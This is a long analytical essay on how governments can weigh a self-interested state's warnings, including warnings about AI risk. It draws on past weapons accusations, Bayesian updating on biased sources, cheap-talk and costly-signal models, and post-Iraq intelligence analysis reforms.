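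The "yellow rain" charge did more lasting damage. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with fungal toxins. Refugees from Laos had described a yellow substance falling from the sky, and an American laboratory reported finding the toxins on leaves and other samples. But British and US Army laboratories found none in the samples they tested. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen, and in 1984 they watched swarms of wild honeybees in Thailand produce showers of yellow droppings. The US government never withdrew the charge, and some researchers still think the refugees had lived through real chemical attacks of some kind.

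Russia made a similar accusation in October 2022, when its defence minister told several Western counterparts that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Ukraine immediately invited the IAEA to inspect. Within two weeks inspectors had visited three places, including the two Russia had named, and found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. One photograph that Russia's foreign ministry published as evidence came from Slovenia, whose government said the picture dated from 2010 and showed smoke detectors.

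### What the record can and cannot teach

| Claim | Evidence shown | Who checked | Time to resolution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet allies use fungal toxins (US, 1981) | Refugees' accounts, a few samples | Other laboratories, university scientists | About 3 years | Samples misread; attacks unproven |
| North Korea hid plutonium work (IAEA, 1992) | Analysis of samples | IAEA | Under a year | Right; amount unknown |
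| Kumchang-ri is a nuclear site (US, 1998) | Press reports of secret intelligence | American team | 9 months | Wrong |
| North Korea is pursuing uranium enrichment (US, 2002) | Very little | Hecker's group | 8 years | Right; forecast of bombs unsupported |
| Khan's ring is supplying Libya (US and Britain, 2003) | Seized centrifuge parts | IAEA, with Libya's help | A few months | Right |
| Syria built a reactor (US, 2008) | Photographs from inside and above | IAEA | 3 years to "very likely", 18 to the fuel | Right; weapons purpose unproven |
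| Ukraine is preparing a dirty bomb (Russia, 2022) | Named sites, a misused photograph | IAEA | 2 weeks | No sign of it |

Four of these seven claims were right, but that does not give the next one a 57% chance of being right, because the score depends on which claims are counted. Of the five American claims, including the one made with Britain, three were right. Adding the claims that Iraq had nuclear, biological and chemical programmes in 2002 makes it three out of eight. Adding the claim about Iraq's missiles and the 2022 warning that Russia would invade Ukraine makes it five out of ten. The score also depends on how the claims are split, since the uranium charge of 2002 could count as one success or as a success and a failure.

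The cases are also famous ones that somebody managed to check, so they are not a random sample. Inspectors could settle the Syrian case only because Assad fell, and there must be other accusations that nobody can test because the accused government is still in power. Accusers also choose which suspicions to publish, and dangers they miss never appear in such a table. Syria began building its reactor in about 2001, but American analysts did not identify it until 2007.

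The cases are more useful for comparing kinds of evidence. When a claim was right, there was usually physical evidence with no good innocent explanation, such as mismatched plutonium and waste, or photographs of a reactor vessel. Physical evidence alone was not enough. The leaves in Southeast Asia and Iraq's aluminium tubes were also real, but bees explained the leaves and rockets explained the tubes. A government judging a claim should therefore ask what else could explain the object, and whether a second laboratory or a specialist outside the claimant's control has examined it. It should not apply this test too strictly, because the uranium charge was largely correct even though the public saw almost no evidence for it.

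The accusations were more accurate about what existed than about what it was for or when it would be ready. North Korea in 1992 and Syria refused inspection and were guilty, but Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no banned weapons left, and North Korea spent months resisting a visit to tunnels that turned out to be empty. Prompt access was more informative than a refusal, and inspectors who had it settled the dirty bomb claim in two weeks.

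## Working out how far an interested source should move you

In 2002 other governments had little more than Washington's word that North Korea was secretly trying to enrich uranium. The United States had a policy to defend and might have made the charge whether or not it was true. Probability theory can help a government decide how far such a claim should change its mind. The calculations are short. Choosing the numbers is harder, but a government that writes them down can see which ones its conclusion depends on.

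### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that a government, before hearing any warning, thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. This starting figure is its prior, which it can also write as odds of 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. Then a source warns of the danger. The government estimates how often this source would give such a warning if the danger were real, and how often if it were not. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior:

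odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

A neutral, well-informed source might say "danger" 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 9, so odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7. This gives a probability of 27 in 34, or 0.79, which is the government's posterior.

Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 situations like this one, the danger is real in 30, and the source warns in 27 of them. The source also warns in 7 of the 70 situations where the danger is not real. The government hears 34 warnings, of which 27 are correct. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* teaches the method with a medical test, where a doctor has to count the healthy patients who test positive as well as the sick ones.

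The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that evidence affects the conclusion only through the likelihood ratio. So a government that knows a source nearly always warns when a danger is real also needs to know how often it warns when there is nothing to fear.

### The same warning from an interested source

Now suppose the source gains from the measure it proposes. It still warns of 90% of real dangers, but it also warns 60% of the time when there is no danger, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5. In the 100 situations, the government now hears 27 correct warnings and 42 false ones, so a warning raises its belief only from 0.30 to 0.39. If the source would warn whatever the facts were, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 0.30.

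Nobody can measure the 60%, but a government can estimate it by asking what else might have led the claimant to speak, such as a commercial advantage, an election or an honest mistake. If it thinks the source would give the warning only 40% of the time when the threat isn't real, its belief rises to 0.49. If it thinks 80%, its belief rises to 0.33. The estimate depends on a good list of other explanations because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a calculation can compare only the explanations somebody has thought of. An analyst who had never heard of Iraq's rockets would have taken the aluminium tubes as much stronger evidence of centrifuges than they were.

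These figures apply to the claimant's word alone. If the claimant also shows evidence that others can examine, that evidence has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose a photograph of a reactor vessel is 20 times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. The photograph would raise belief from 0.30 to 0.90, even if it came from an interested source, provided that experts had ruled out forgery. If the claimant's warning was based on the photograph, the government should not count the warning as additional evidence.

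### When the source speaks against its interest

The interested source denies the danger in 10% of the cases where it is real and in 40% of those where it is not. The denial therefore has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and lowers belief in the danger from 0.30 to 0.10, whereas the same source's warning raised it by only nine points. A statement against interest, one that hurts the source's own policy, deserves more weight because the source would seldom make it without good reason.

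People seem to reason this way without calculating. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, asked 145 British participants to judge what someone should believe after hearing claims about government policies in an imaginary country. Participants found a source more persuasive when its claim went against its usual political side, and the effect was somewhat larger than the researchers' Bayesian model predicted. In some cases they trusted a partisan who spoke against his side slightly more than they trusted a neutral person, though the researchers thought this was probably noise.

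In the worked example, it would be a mistake to treat the interested source's denial of danger as stronger evidence than the neutral source's. Belief falls to 0.045 when the neutral source says there is no danger, which is lower than after the same statement from the interested source. The interested source's denial is striking only compared with its own warnings.

A government also has to work out whose interest a statement hurts. The 2007 estimate on Iran looks like strong evidence because President Bush's administration published it even though it hurt his campaign for sanctions. But if the analysts who wrote it wanted to discourage a more forceful policy, as John Bolton suspected, the finding served their interest and deserves less weight.

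If denials lower belief, silence should usually lower it a little too. In the example, the interested source has a 69% chance of warning, which would raise belief to 0.39, and a 31% chance of not warning, which would lower it to 0.10. The weighted average is 0.30, which is where the government started. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a blog post about car advertisements, explains that this always holds, so anyone who expects a pitch to leave them more convinced on average is biased. A government makes the same mistake if it grows more worried at each American warning but never less worried when Washington could have warned and did not.

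### Why bias does not prove a claim false

A biased source makes claims that serve its interests, and some of those claims are true. Young and de‐Wit give the example of a politician who has repeatedly defended their own party's disastrous policies. If asked about a party policy that worked, the politician will praise it as always, and this time will be right. A listener who had noted only that the politician was usually wrong would expect another wrong answer.

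Textbooks on argument have traditionally treated attacks on a speaker's credibility as fallacies. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes newer work that accepts a speaker's characteristics as evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much those characteristics can prove. A source's interest in giving a warning pulls the warning's likelihood ratio down towards 1, where the warning is no evidence either way. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the ratio fell below 1, meaning that the source warned more often when there was no danger than when there was.

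A warning from an interested source can make the danger seem less likely. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) starts from studies in which bad news about a candidate made some voters like the candidate more, and describes situations in which a rational but suspicious listener would react this way. A state might, for instance, deal quietly with real dangers and publicize mainly invented ones. If it warned in 40% of real cases and 60% of unreal ones, a warning would lower a listener's belief that the danger was real from 0.30 to 0.22. But a government hearing the warning would need specific evidence of such a habit to react this way, and a motive to exaggerate is not enough.

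### Five reports, or one report five times

Likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply. Five independent reports, each with a ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 7.6, which raises belief from 0.30 to 0.76. So five weak sources can together be almost as convincing as the neutral expert. But if one source gives the same report five times, or five governments pass on one agent's story, the ratio is still 1.5 and belief should rise only to 0.39. A government that multiplies the five ratios anyway will be nearly twice as confident as it should be. If the five reports come from two separate origins, the ratio is 2.25 and belief rises to 0.49.

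The multiplication is valid only if each source reports on what it has seen and, in the words of *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, "is not affected by what other sources have to report". Sources with separate evidence may still not meet this condition. Suppose five allies have their own satellites but depend on the claimant for their defence, and would all support it whatever the pictures showed. Their five warnings would then have a common cause other than the danger, and together would be worth little more than one. A warning from a country that would lose from the measure is more useful, because the same motive cannot explain it.

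Asking more sources can leave the listener worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that this can happen when disclosing verifiable evidence has a downside for the source, because each source may reveal less when another is also speaking.

### Learning about a source from its past claims

Now suppose the government doesn't know what kind of source it is dealing with, and thinks the source is equally likely to be neutral or interested. On average, such a source would give a warning in 35% of cases where there is no danger, so its first warning raises the government's belief that there is danger from 0.30 to 0.52.

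Inspectors then find that there was no danger. An interested source was six times as likely as a neutral source to give that false warning, so the probability that this source is interested rises from 50% to 86%. If it then warns of another danger with the same prior, belief in that danger should rise only to 0.42. If that warning is also false, the next one should raise belief only to 0.40, close to the 0.39 for a source that is certainly interested, so most of the loss of trust comes after the first false warning.

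If the first warning had proved correct, the government would have learned nothing about the source's honesty, because in this example both kinds of source warn of 90% of real dangers. It learns more when the source could have raised a false alarm and did not. One such case raises the chance that the source is neutral to 69%, and the next warning should then raise belief in the danger to 60%. The correct American accusation about Syria's reactor is good evidence that US agencies can find a hidden reactor, but weaker evidence that they would not have accused an innocent country. A government reviewing a source's past accusations should look at the share that proved false, which in the example is about a fifth for the neutral source and three fifths for the interested one.

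A clever source can exploit this kind of learning. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models a listener who can judge a speaker's motives only by what the speaker does. The speaker gains credibility by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and may at some point benefit from using that credibility to deceive. Morris (1997) explains that in such models a biased adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. A record of honesty on small matters is therefore weak evidence that a source is being honest when it has a lot at stake. Its record in cases where it had as much to gain from lying is a better guide. Even a statement against the source's own interest may be meant to build credibility, if making it did the source little harm.

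In Morris's own model, honest advisers face a different problem. If biased advisers tend to recommend one thing, anyone who recommends it looks more biased, even when the recommendation is right. On a minor question, an honest adviser may therefore hold back true advice in order to be believed later. When the question is important enough, the adviser can still tell the truth despite looking biased. Officials who sincerely worry about a modest AI danger might likewise keep quiet to avoid sounding as if they want to hold other countries back, so their silence would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

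### Does a record on weapons carry over to AI?

Other governments are most familiar with America's record of claims about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. How useful that record is for judging American claims about AI depends on why the past claims were right or wrong. Young and de‐Wit's model helps with this question because it separates a source's bias from its expertise.

Expertise in judging weapons programs carries over poorly to AI. The agencies that recognized a reactor at al-Kibar relied on satellite pictures and decades of knowledge about reactors, which would not help them much to judge what an AI model can do. The companies that build the models know more about them, but have made hardly any public accusations that others later checked. Past failures with technical causes are also a poor guide, so the CIA's misjudgment of Iraq's aluminium tubes is weak evidence of how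 well it would judge an AI model.

Bias carries over from one subject to another if the motive is the same. A government that exaggerated to win support for a war might not exaggerate to protect an export control, but a wish to stay ahead of rivals could affect its claims about both nuclear technology and AI. In a second study, Young and de‐Wit told 724 participants what neutral experts had found about a tax policy, then showed them what a newspaper wrote about it, and later what the same newspaper wrote about a crime policy. They report that their model predicted well how people judged sources and claims in both studies. People carry an impression of bias from one subject to another, at least when both concern the same government, though this does not show that they are right to do so.

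The United States is too broad a source to have a single record. Its agencies disagreed about Iraq's weapons, and some of the dissenters were right. A president's habit of overselling may end when the president and staff leave office, but the analysts and their rules for reviewing sources mostly stay. A government should therefore ask which body made the assessment and who turned it into a public claim, and judge each step by the record of whoever took it.

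If no past record seems relevant, a government still has to assume something about the source's reliability. One strategy described in *Knowledge through social networks* is to assume that an unknown source is moderately reliable, for example right 66% of the time whether or not the danger is real. Its warning would then raise belief from 0.30 to 0.45. An interested source with a ratio of 1.5 would have raised it to 0.39, so in this example, deciding whether the old record applies changes the result by six percentage points. That decision matters much more if the alternative is to treat the claimant as a neutral expert, which would raise belief to 0.79.

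The other strategy is to judge the source by how plausible its claim is, which is reasonable up to a point because a source that makes unlikely claims is probably less reliable. But if a government trusts a source less because it doubts a warning, then uses that lower trust to discount the same warning further, it counts its own doubt twice. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) shows how repeated updating like this can lead a learner to find credible only those views of its sources that support the evidence it already accepts. A government can avoid this by estimating the source's reliability from other cases before it hears the new claim.

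### What an interested adviser is good for

A government may have good reason to consult interested sources as well as neutral ones. Randall Calvert, a political scientist, showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker may do better with biased advice than with neutral advice, even if the biased advice is no easier to get.

In the example, the interested source warned of only 90% of real dangers, but a source eager to raise the alarm would probably miss fewer. Suppose it misses 1%, and still gives false warnings 60% of the time when there is no danger. Suppose also that the danger is so grave that the government will accept the restriction unless the chance of it falls below 2%. If the neutral source denies the danger, the chance is still 4.5%, so the government accepts the restriction whatever that source says. If the alarmist denies it, the chance falls to about 1%, which is low enough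 for the government to refuse. Only the alarmist's advice can change the decision, even though it gives false warnings six times as often as the neutral source.

*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, using three historical cases. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts leaders to a policy's bad consequences before they adopt it, in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot. If officials who have long supported chip controls say that one chip is safe to sell, a foreign government learns more from that than from their next ten warnings.

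A well-informed but biased source may also be better than a friendly one that knows little. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult either adviser or both. As the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may have to stop consulting the friendly one to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead. A small country judging a great power's AI claim may face a similar choice between that power and an ally with no advanced models of its own, although it cannot stop the great power from speaking.

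### Where the prior comes from when nothing like it has happened

The prior is the easiest number to attack. If an event has not happened in n similar cases, and nothing else is known, a simple rule puts the chance of it happening in the next case at 1/(n+2). After 98 releases of frontier models without a certain kind of disaster, the rule gives a 1% chance for the next release. If a government instead counts four years without the disaster, the rule gives 17% for the next year. Whoever applies the rule must choose which cases to count and assume that the next case resembles the earlier ones. New models are more capable than old ones, so the absence of a disaster with the old ones may be weak evidence about the new ones.

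Testimony can still be useful when the prior is very low. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) extends the rule to cases where the listener knows of the events only from reports. As reports of ordinary events accumulate, the listener comes to see both the uncommon event and false reports as less likely, at about the same rate. A single report of the uncommon event can therefore make it believable. This reasoning is weaker for an interested claimant, because its honest reports about ordinary events do not show that it would be honest when it could benefit from a false alarm.

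The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a prior as a judgement of plausibility, which can draw on known facts and mechanisms, and allows a range where a single figure would be false precision. A government can then repeat the calculation at both ends of the range:

| What the government hears | Prior 0.10 | Prior 0.30 | Prior 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral source warns | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
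| Interested source warns | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Source that always warns does so | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Interested source says there is no danger | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Five independent interested sources warn | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| One interested source warns five times | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The interested source's warning never adds more than about ten percentage points. Two governments that start with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.60 will therefore still disagree after hearing it, without either having made a mistake. Kartik and colleagues proved that when two parties have different priors, each should expect better evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to its own prior. A claimant that believes its warning should therefore expect a good test to move doubters toward its view. If it refuses one, it may be protecting a secret source, or it may doubt that the test would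 support its claim.

The table also shows when the prior is worth arguing about. If a government would accept the measure at 0.14 as well as at 0.69, it does not need to settle the prior. If it would accept at 0.69 but refuse at 0.14, it cannot decide on the claimant's word alone and needs evidence with a higher likelihood ratio.

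## Telling costly signals from cheap talk

In the worked example, an interested source's warning raised belief in a danger only from 0.30 to 0.39. A truthful claimant will want to be more convincing than that. Stronger words won't help much, because they are cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice from the speaker whether it is true or false. A costly signal is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice that a sincere claimant would find worthwhile and an insincere one would not.

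### How much an interested claimant can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things. Wolitzky (2024) sets out the usual teaching version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Suppose the size of a danger is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The claimant knows the size, but the judging government does not. The government wants its response to match the danger, so a danger of 0.4 calls for a response of 0.4. The claimant always wants a response larger by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the response it wants and the one it gets.

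Suppose b is 0.1 and the government believes exact figures. A claimant that put the danger at 0.4 would then report 0.5 and get the response it wanted. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the claimant would add more, and exact figures would stop meaning anything.

The government can still believe two vaguer messages, "the danger is below 0.3" and "the danger is above 0.3". It responds to each with the middle of its range, 0.15 for the first and 0.65 for the second. A claimant that sees a danger of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does better by telling the truth. At a danger of exactly 0.3 it wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers the low message when the danger is below 0.3 and the high message when the danger is above 0.3.

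The same reasoning gives the cut for any b. A claimant at the cut c wants a response of c + b, but can get only c/2 or (c + 1)/2. It is indifferent when c + b is halfway between them, which happens at c = 1/2 − 2b. A third message is impossible at b = 0.1, because each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, and the available length is only 1.

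At b = 0.25 the cut falls to zero. A claimant that sees almost no danger wants a response slightly above 0.25. Admitting the truth would get it a response of about 0, while raising the alarm would get it 0.5, which is slightly closer to what it wants. Every claimant therefore raises the alarm, so the government learns nothing and responds with 0.5 whatever it hears.

When a moderately biased claimant calls a danger "catastrophic" rather than "serious", the stronger word adds no information. At a bias of b = 0.1, either word means only that the danger is above 0.3. Both sides would do better in this model if more information got through, so an honest claimant has a reason to give something up to be believed.

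A very biased claimant can still be informative about comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who earns the same from either of two goods. The buyer can't trust what the seller says about their quality, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. A government could likewise ask a claimant which of two AI dangers is worse. The answer is useful only if the claimant would gain equally from restrictions on either.

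### When the price makes a claim believable

Suppose a sincere claimant gains 10 if other countries believe it and show restraint: 6 because their restraint protects it from a real danger, and 4 because it holds back competitors. An insincere claimant sees no danger and gains only the 4. If convincing the others takes a sacrifice of 6, the sincere claimant will make it and the insincere one will not. Both would make a sacrifice of 3, so it would prove nothing, and neither would make one of 11.

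An outsider can often estimate what an act costs the claimant but has to guess what the claimant gains. If holding back competitors is worth 8 instead of 4, an insincere claimant will also pay 6, and only an act costing between 8 and 14 separates sincere claimants from insincere ones. The more supporters of a restriction would profit from it, the more they have to give up to show that they are sincere. Side benefits also have to be subtracted, so an act that costs 6 and brings 3 in good publicity has a net cost of 3.

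Real acts rarely separate sincere claimants from insincere ones perfectly. If a government thinks 80% of sincere claimants would take a certain step and 20% of insincere ones would, the step is evidence of sincerity with a likelihood ratio of 4.

Such a signal can also show nothing beyond sincerity. The enormous expense of invading Iraq is some evidence that American and British leaders believed their own claims, or wanted Saddam Hussein gone for other reasons, but it is no evidence that he had the weapons.

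Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions credible. They can sink costs by paying for something at the start, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through, usually because voters at home would punish them. Some acts do both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilization whatever happens, but that mobilizing also improves its chances if war comes. In his model, unlike models with only one of these effects, a state may mobilize as a bluff.

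Fearon was writing about threats and commitments. For a risk claim, tying one's hands would mean accepting a penalty if the claim proves false. Voters have not reliably imposed one. George W. Bush and Tony Blair both won re-election after searchers had failed to find Iraq's supposed stockpiles. A claimant could instead write the penalty into the measure, for example by promising to lift a chip restriction on a fixed date unless an outside laboratory confirms the danger. A claimant that was right would give up little by making this promise, but an insincere one would expect to lose the restriction. The promise is less credible if the next president can break it.

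### Why a claimant with good evidence may hide it

Evidence that others can check is better than any gesture. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. If claimants lost nothing by disclosing their proof, any that withheld it would look as if they had none. But a state can lose a great deal by publishing intelligence.

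Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, describe states that want to reveal another country's violation but fear exposing the sources and methods behind the discovery. Once the accused government knows how it was caught, it can arrest the agent or hide the next site better. A state that would lose more from exposing a source than it would gain from being believed will keep quiet, even if it is sincere. Secrecy is therefore only weak evidence of a bluff.

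One proposed solution is an international body that can keep secrets. A state gives its evidence to the body, which analyses and acts on it without revealing its source. If the body protects sources better, states should share more, inspectors should find more, and fewer governments should risk building secret plants.

Carnegie and Carson tested this with new data on intelligence disclosures and with all known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the IAEA became better at shielding intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science teaching site. The increase in sharing supports their theory more directly than the fall in secret facilities, which could also have other causes, such as the wider inspection rights that the additional protocol has offered since 1997.

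The arrangement also has drawbacks for everyone else. States gain influence over the body by choosing what to give it, and the secrecy makes it harder for a government judging a claim to count the sources behind it, as with the "alleged studies" on Iran. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

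Enforcers have another reason for silence besides fear for their sources. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations can weaken a rule by showing how common cheating is and making other states feel more threatened. Enforcers who understand this publicize only some of what they know.

Companies face a similar problem. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* extends the argument to commercially sensitive information, and an AI developer's best evidence of danger may be a trade secret. That evidence may also be dangerous to share. A full record of a model helping someone design a germ weapon would be convincing, but it could help someone else make one. No treaty has created a body that could receive such evidence from AI companies the way the IAEA receives intelligence from states.

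### Whether going public persuades other countries

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain published an unusual amount of intelligence about its plans. American intelligence officials have called their sharing before and during the war unprecedented in breadth and speed, according to US Army War College Press (2026). But much of what the public was told came without evidence. In early February, Washington said that Russia planned to film a fake attack as a pretext for war. John reports for CNN in *The West is a player in the Ukraine information war* that the government released none of the underlying evidence, which led to a heated exchange with journalists.

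The warning of an invasion was more credible than the story about the film, because everyone would soon see whether Russian troops crossed the border. The film story was harder to test, because if no film appeared, Washington could say that exposure had stopped it. Germany and France were sceptical of the invasion warning at first, partly because of past intelligence failures.

Outsiders could check part of the larger warning, since commercial satellites had photographed the Russian troops. In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) argue that private satellite owners give the public information that governments no longer control. A government can publish a site's coordinates and let others photograph it, which reveals less about its own satellites than releasing its own images would. Outsiders have no comparable way to look inside a data centre and see what a model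 can do.

In an essay that Lawfare discusses, former CIA officers David Gioe and Michael Morell argue that using intelligence as a tool of policy makes it more likely, in the longer term, that someone will use it as a political weapon, which would damage the agencies' reputation for objectivity.

Experiments give some idea of how foreigners react to a bare accusation. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim 2025) reports an October 2024 survey of 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. Some read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes in Ukraine, some read that the International Criminal Court had accused them, and a control group read neither. All then judged how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed such crimes.

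The American accusation made people slightly less likely to think Russia was guilty. Belief fell most, by about four points out of 100, among people who had already thought Russia broke the laws of war but distrusted the United States. The accusation also lowered trust in the United States by about 1.5 points. The court's accusation left average belief almost unchanged, because it raised belief among some people and lowered it among others.

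Chaudoin and Lim explain the backlash with a Bayesian model in which people who think a source is wrong more often than right become less likely to believe a claim when that source makes it. This fits the participants who distrusted the United States. The model also suggests that people who trusted the United States more than most should have been persuaded, but they were not. Many had probably heard the accusation before.

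The participants saw no photographs or intercepts, so the study does not show how foreigners respond to published intelligence. They were also members of the public, whereas a government has specialists who can examine what it receives. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) comes closer to testing the release of secrets. It reports two survey experiments on selective revelations, such as remarks by unnamed officials, and argues that these can increase support for using force because people infer that the policy will succeed, which is different from believing that the danger exists. A government judging such claims would learn more from an experiment that gave one group an American warning about AI and another group the same warning with test results attached.

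### Acts that would make an AI warning more believable

**Accepting the same limits.** A state that wants to cap the size of AI models could support its risk claim by holding its own companies to the same cap. If it only wanted to stay ahead, this would defeat its purpose. But a leading country might gladly accept a freeze that preserved its lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, let five states keep the nuclear weapons that the others renounced. A government judging the claim should ask whether the cap would stop the claimant's next model, and whether anyone could detect a secret breach.

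**Opening its laboratories.** Outside testers might discover that a danger is invented, so giving them access is riskier for an insincere claimant than for a sincere one. The difference shrinks if the claimant picks the testers and decides what they may report. Agreeing before a test to publish the result, whatever it is, makes the signal more credible. Wolitzky notes that a speaker who can commit to a disclosure rule before seeing the facts can achieve more than one who chooses what to say afterward.

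When a government bans exports, the lost revenue comes mostly from its companies, and an insincere government might accept that loss if the ban hurt foreign competitors more. Companies also lose little when they can sell the same scarce chips to someone else. Washington did the opposite of sending a costly signal when it took a share of the revenue from Nvidia's H20 sales to China.

**Paying for the restricted countries' defences.** A claimant that says a model could help criminals break into hospital computers could fund better security for hospitals in the countries it wants to deny the model. A sincere claimant has good reason to do this, because attacks cross borders and other countries may build similar models anyway. An insincere one might also pay if the sum were small compared with its gain from the restriction, or if the money had to be spent on its own companies' products. A large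 grant that the recipient can spend with any supplier is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity.

Refusing such a step is some evidence against the claim if the step would be a small sacrifice compared with the danger the claimant describes. The evidence is weaker if a legislature or a company blocked the step, since the officials who issued the warning may have wanted to take it.

### A company that withholds its own model

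An AI company sometimes declares its newest model too dangerous for general release, as the American company Anthropic did when it restricted access to Claude Mythos. The lost sales make this look like a costly signal, but the company also gains prestige for having built something extraordinary. That prestige may attract investors and staff and win it influence over future rules. Suppose the lost sales are worth 6, the prestige 3, and the computing power freed for other work 2. The net loss is then 1, which a company that saw no danger might also accept.

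OpenAI, another American developer, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, citing possible misuse, and released it that November. GPT-2 was a research model that the company gave away, so OpenAI had hardly any sales to lose.

Withholding a model usually costs a company more over time, because the publicity comes at the start while the lost sales accumulate. A year of withholding is therefore better evidence than a month, unless the company is meanwhile selling access to a few large customers at a high price. Outside tests help too, because they rule out the possibility that the model is disappointing or too expensive to run. But they mainly support the capability claim, that the model can do what the company says, and a company that wanted prestige would welcome them. An impressive result may be little evidence for the separate outcome claim, that release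 would lead to serious harm.

The company's behaviour when a competitor releases an equally capable model is harder to interpret. If it releases its own model the same week, it may have been protecting its reputation all along, or it may have sincerely concluded that withholding no longer protected anyone. Outsiders can tell these motives apart more easily if the company had already said what would have to change for it to release the model.

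## Finding out whether the assessors are free to disagree

A costly signal can show that a claimant believes its own warning. But that belief usually rests on analysts' work, which is much weaker evidence if they could not safely have reached a different conclusion. After the Iraq failure, the United States and Britain changed their rules to make disagreement safer and easier to see. A government judging the claim can read those rules in an afternoon, but it will need longer to find out whether they still protect analysts who disagree.

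### What changed after Iraq

Until 2004 the director of the CIA also led the other US intelligence agencies, so the man whose agency had misread the aluminium tubes was also in charge of the joint estimate. The intelligence reform act of December 2004 gave the second job to a new official, the Director of National Intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* requires the Director to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished reports are "objective, independent of political considerations" and based on all available sources.

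Directive 203 turns this into working rules. The Director's office issued them in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, lists nine standards for analysts' work. Several correspond to faults in the Iraq estimate:

| Fault in 2002 | What analysts must do now |
|---|---|
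| Readers did not learn how much depended on Curveball | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources |
| Analysts treated their assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons as if it were evidence | Separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives |
| "Suggests" became a flat statement | Express uncertainty and explain any change from earlier judgements |

Agencies recorded dissents before these rules existed, including the two about the tubes in 2002. The reforms did not require a president who publishes a judgement to publish the dissents with it.

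The 2004 act also gave analysts an ombudsman to hear complaints about political pressure. ODNI later made the post an independent entity, but the ombudsman still reports to one of the Director's deputies, which is awkward if the pressure comes from the Director. Zulauf, in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, reminds colleagues that the standards are a legal requirement as well as a good idea, and asks whether everyone pays attention to them. As ombudsman, he told the Senate in January 2021 that some China analysts had been reluctant to report Chinese interference in the 2020 election because they disliked President Trump's policies. Russia analysts had complained to him that managers were holding back their work. His willingness to criticize both sides is a good sign, and his report also shows that Trump's complaints about biased analysts had some basis.

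In Britain, Lord Butler recommended that a senior person "demonstrably beyond influence", and probably in his last post, chair the Joint Intelligence Committee, which approves the national assessments. Someone who expects no further promotion has less reason to please a prime minister. The government appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis to set standards, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, strengthened its checks on sources. After Chilcot's report, the Ministry of Defence published guidance encouraging officials to challenge plans.

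### Did the reforms make analysts more accurate?

Nobody has shown that they did. US agencies check a random sample of their reports every year and grade them from 0 to 3 on each standard, but Riehle explains that the graders leave out the standard on accuracy because accuracy is so hard to judge. The other grades depend on who gives them. In an experiment described in *Better Together*, 15 people graded 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual graders were unreliable despite their training, and the researchers recommend using at least three. The Director's office uses two graders and a third person who reviews their work, but the Defense Intelligence Agency uses only two graders.

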